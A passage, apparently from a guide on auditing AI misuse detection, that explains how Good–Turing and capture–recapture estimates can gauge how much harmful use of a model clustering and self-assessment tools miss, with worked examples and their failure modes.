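Rarity is much less of a problem for a classifier, because it judges each item separately and doesn't need similar ones nearby. *Beyond Captions* (2026) tests one that selects medically relevant content from scientific articles. It recognised 99 of 113 relevant items on topics with 2 to 20 articles, and 94 of 110 on topics with at least 419. The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected items, so these shares aren't the classifier's recall on the whole corpus, but they show no sign that it did worse on rare topics.

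### Good–Turing estimates

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how much a sample has missed, using only what it contains. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 randomly chosen harmful conversations and sorts them into 12 kinds of misuse, six of which occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of harmful conversations that belong to unseen kinds is

number of kinds seen once / number of conversations read = 6 / 200 = 3%

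This works because we can set aside each conversation in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other 199. For six of the 200 it doesn't, so the next conversation should also be of a new kind about 3% of the time.

The estimate doesn't show how many kinds are missing or how bad they are. The unseen 3% could be one kind of misuse or thirty. The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewer sorts, since someone who separates romance scams by platform will have more kinds that occur only once. Repeated requests distort it too, because if one operator sends the same unusual request 50 times, that kind no longer counts as seen once, even though only one person is responsible. Counting accounts instead of conversations avoids this.

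The formula doesn't work on the output of a clustering pipeline. It relies on kinds that occur only once, and a minimum cluster size of ten removes all of them, so the estimate is always zero. The reviewer has to use a random sample taken before clustering. Even then, the estimate covers only misuse that the reviewer can recognise, so it leaves out harmful requests filed as harmless.

### Capture–recapture

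Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A safety team can do the same with two detectors. Suppose clustering leads to 40 abusive accounts, self-assessment leads to 50, and 20 accounts are on both lists. Clustering found 20 of the 50 accounts that self-assessment found, a recall of 40%. If it also found 40% of all abusive accounts, the total is

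40 × 50 / 20 = 100

The two lists contain 70 different accounts, so about 30 are still missing.

The calculation assumes that an account found by one detector is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is rarely true, because obvious misuse is easier for both. Suppose there are 300 abusive accounts, of which 100 are obvious and 200 are veiled. Each detector independently finds 80% of the obvious accounts and 5% of the veiled ones:

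| | True number | Found by each detector | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious accounts | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Veiled accounts | 200 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 300 | 90 | 64.5 |

The estimate is 90 × 90 / 64.5, or about 126. The detectors have found about 116 different accounts, so the team would conclude that only ten are missing, when about 184 are. If neither detector could find any veiled accounts, the estimate would be exactly 100, and the team would be even more confident.

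Clio and self-assessment may well miss the same misuse, because both rely on Claude models to describe what a user is doing. If Claude mistakes a stalker's question for an ordinary request for car advice, both can miss it. Reports from victims, payment records or tips from other companies would make a better second list than self-assessment, since they don't depend on how Claude reads the text.

The estimate can also be too high. Clustering is best at finding large coordinated groups, while self-assessment can flag a single harmful request, so the two lists may have few accounts in common. Including innocent accounts can also raise the estimate. In the first example, adding ten to each list, with none in common, raises it from 100 to 50 × 60 / 20 = 150, so staff should investigate the accounts before counting them.

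In Yüce and colleagues' study of more than 270,000 Reddit posts and comments about AI in education, LDA gave 17 usable themes, including three that BERTopic missed entirely. BERTopic found one that LDA missed, the posts about law degrees. If the other 14 themes count as found by both, although BERTopic often merged several into one topic, the estimated total is 17 × 15 / 14, or 18.2. The two methods together found 18, so they seem to have missed almost none of the themes that many people wrote about. Neither would be likely to find a theme that occurred in only a dozen posts, because both are designed to find common themes.
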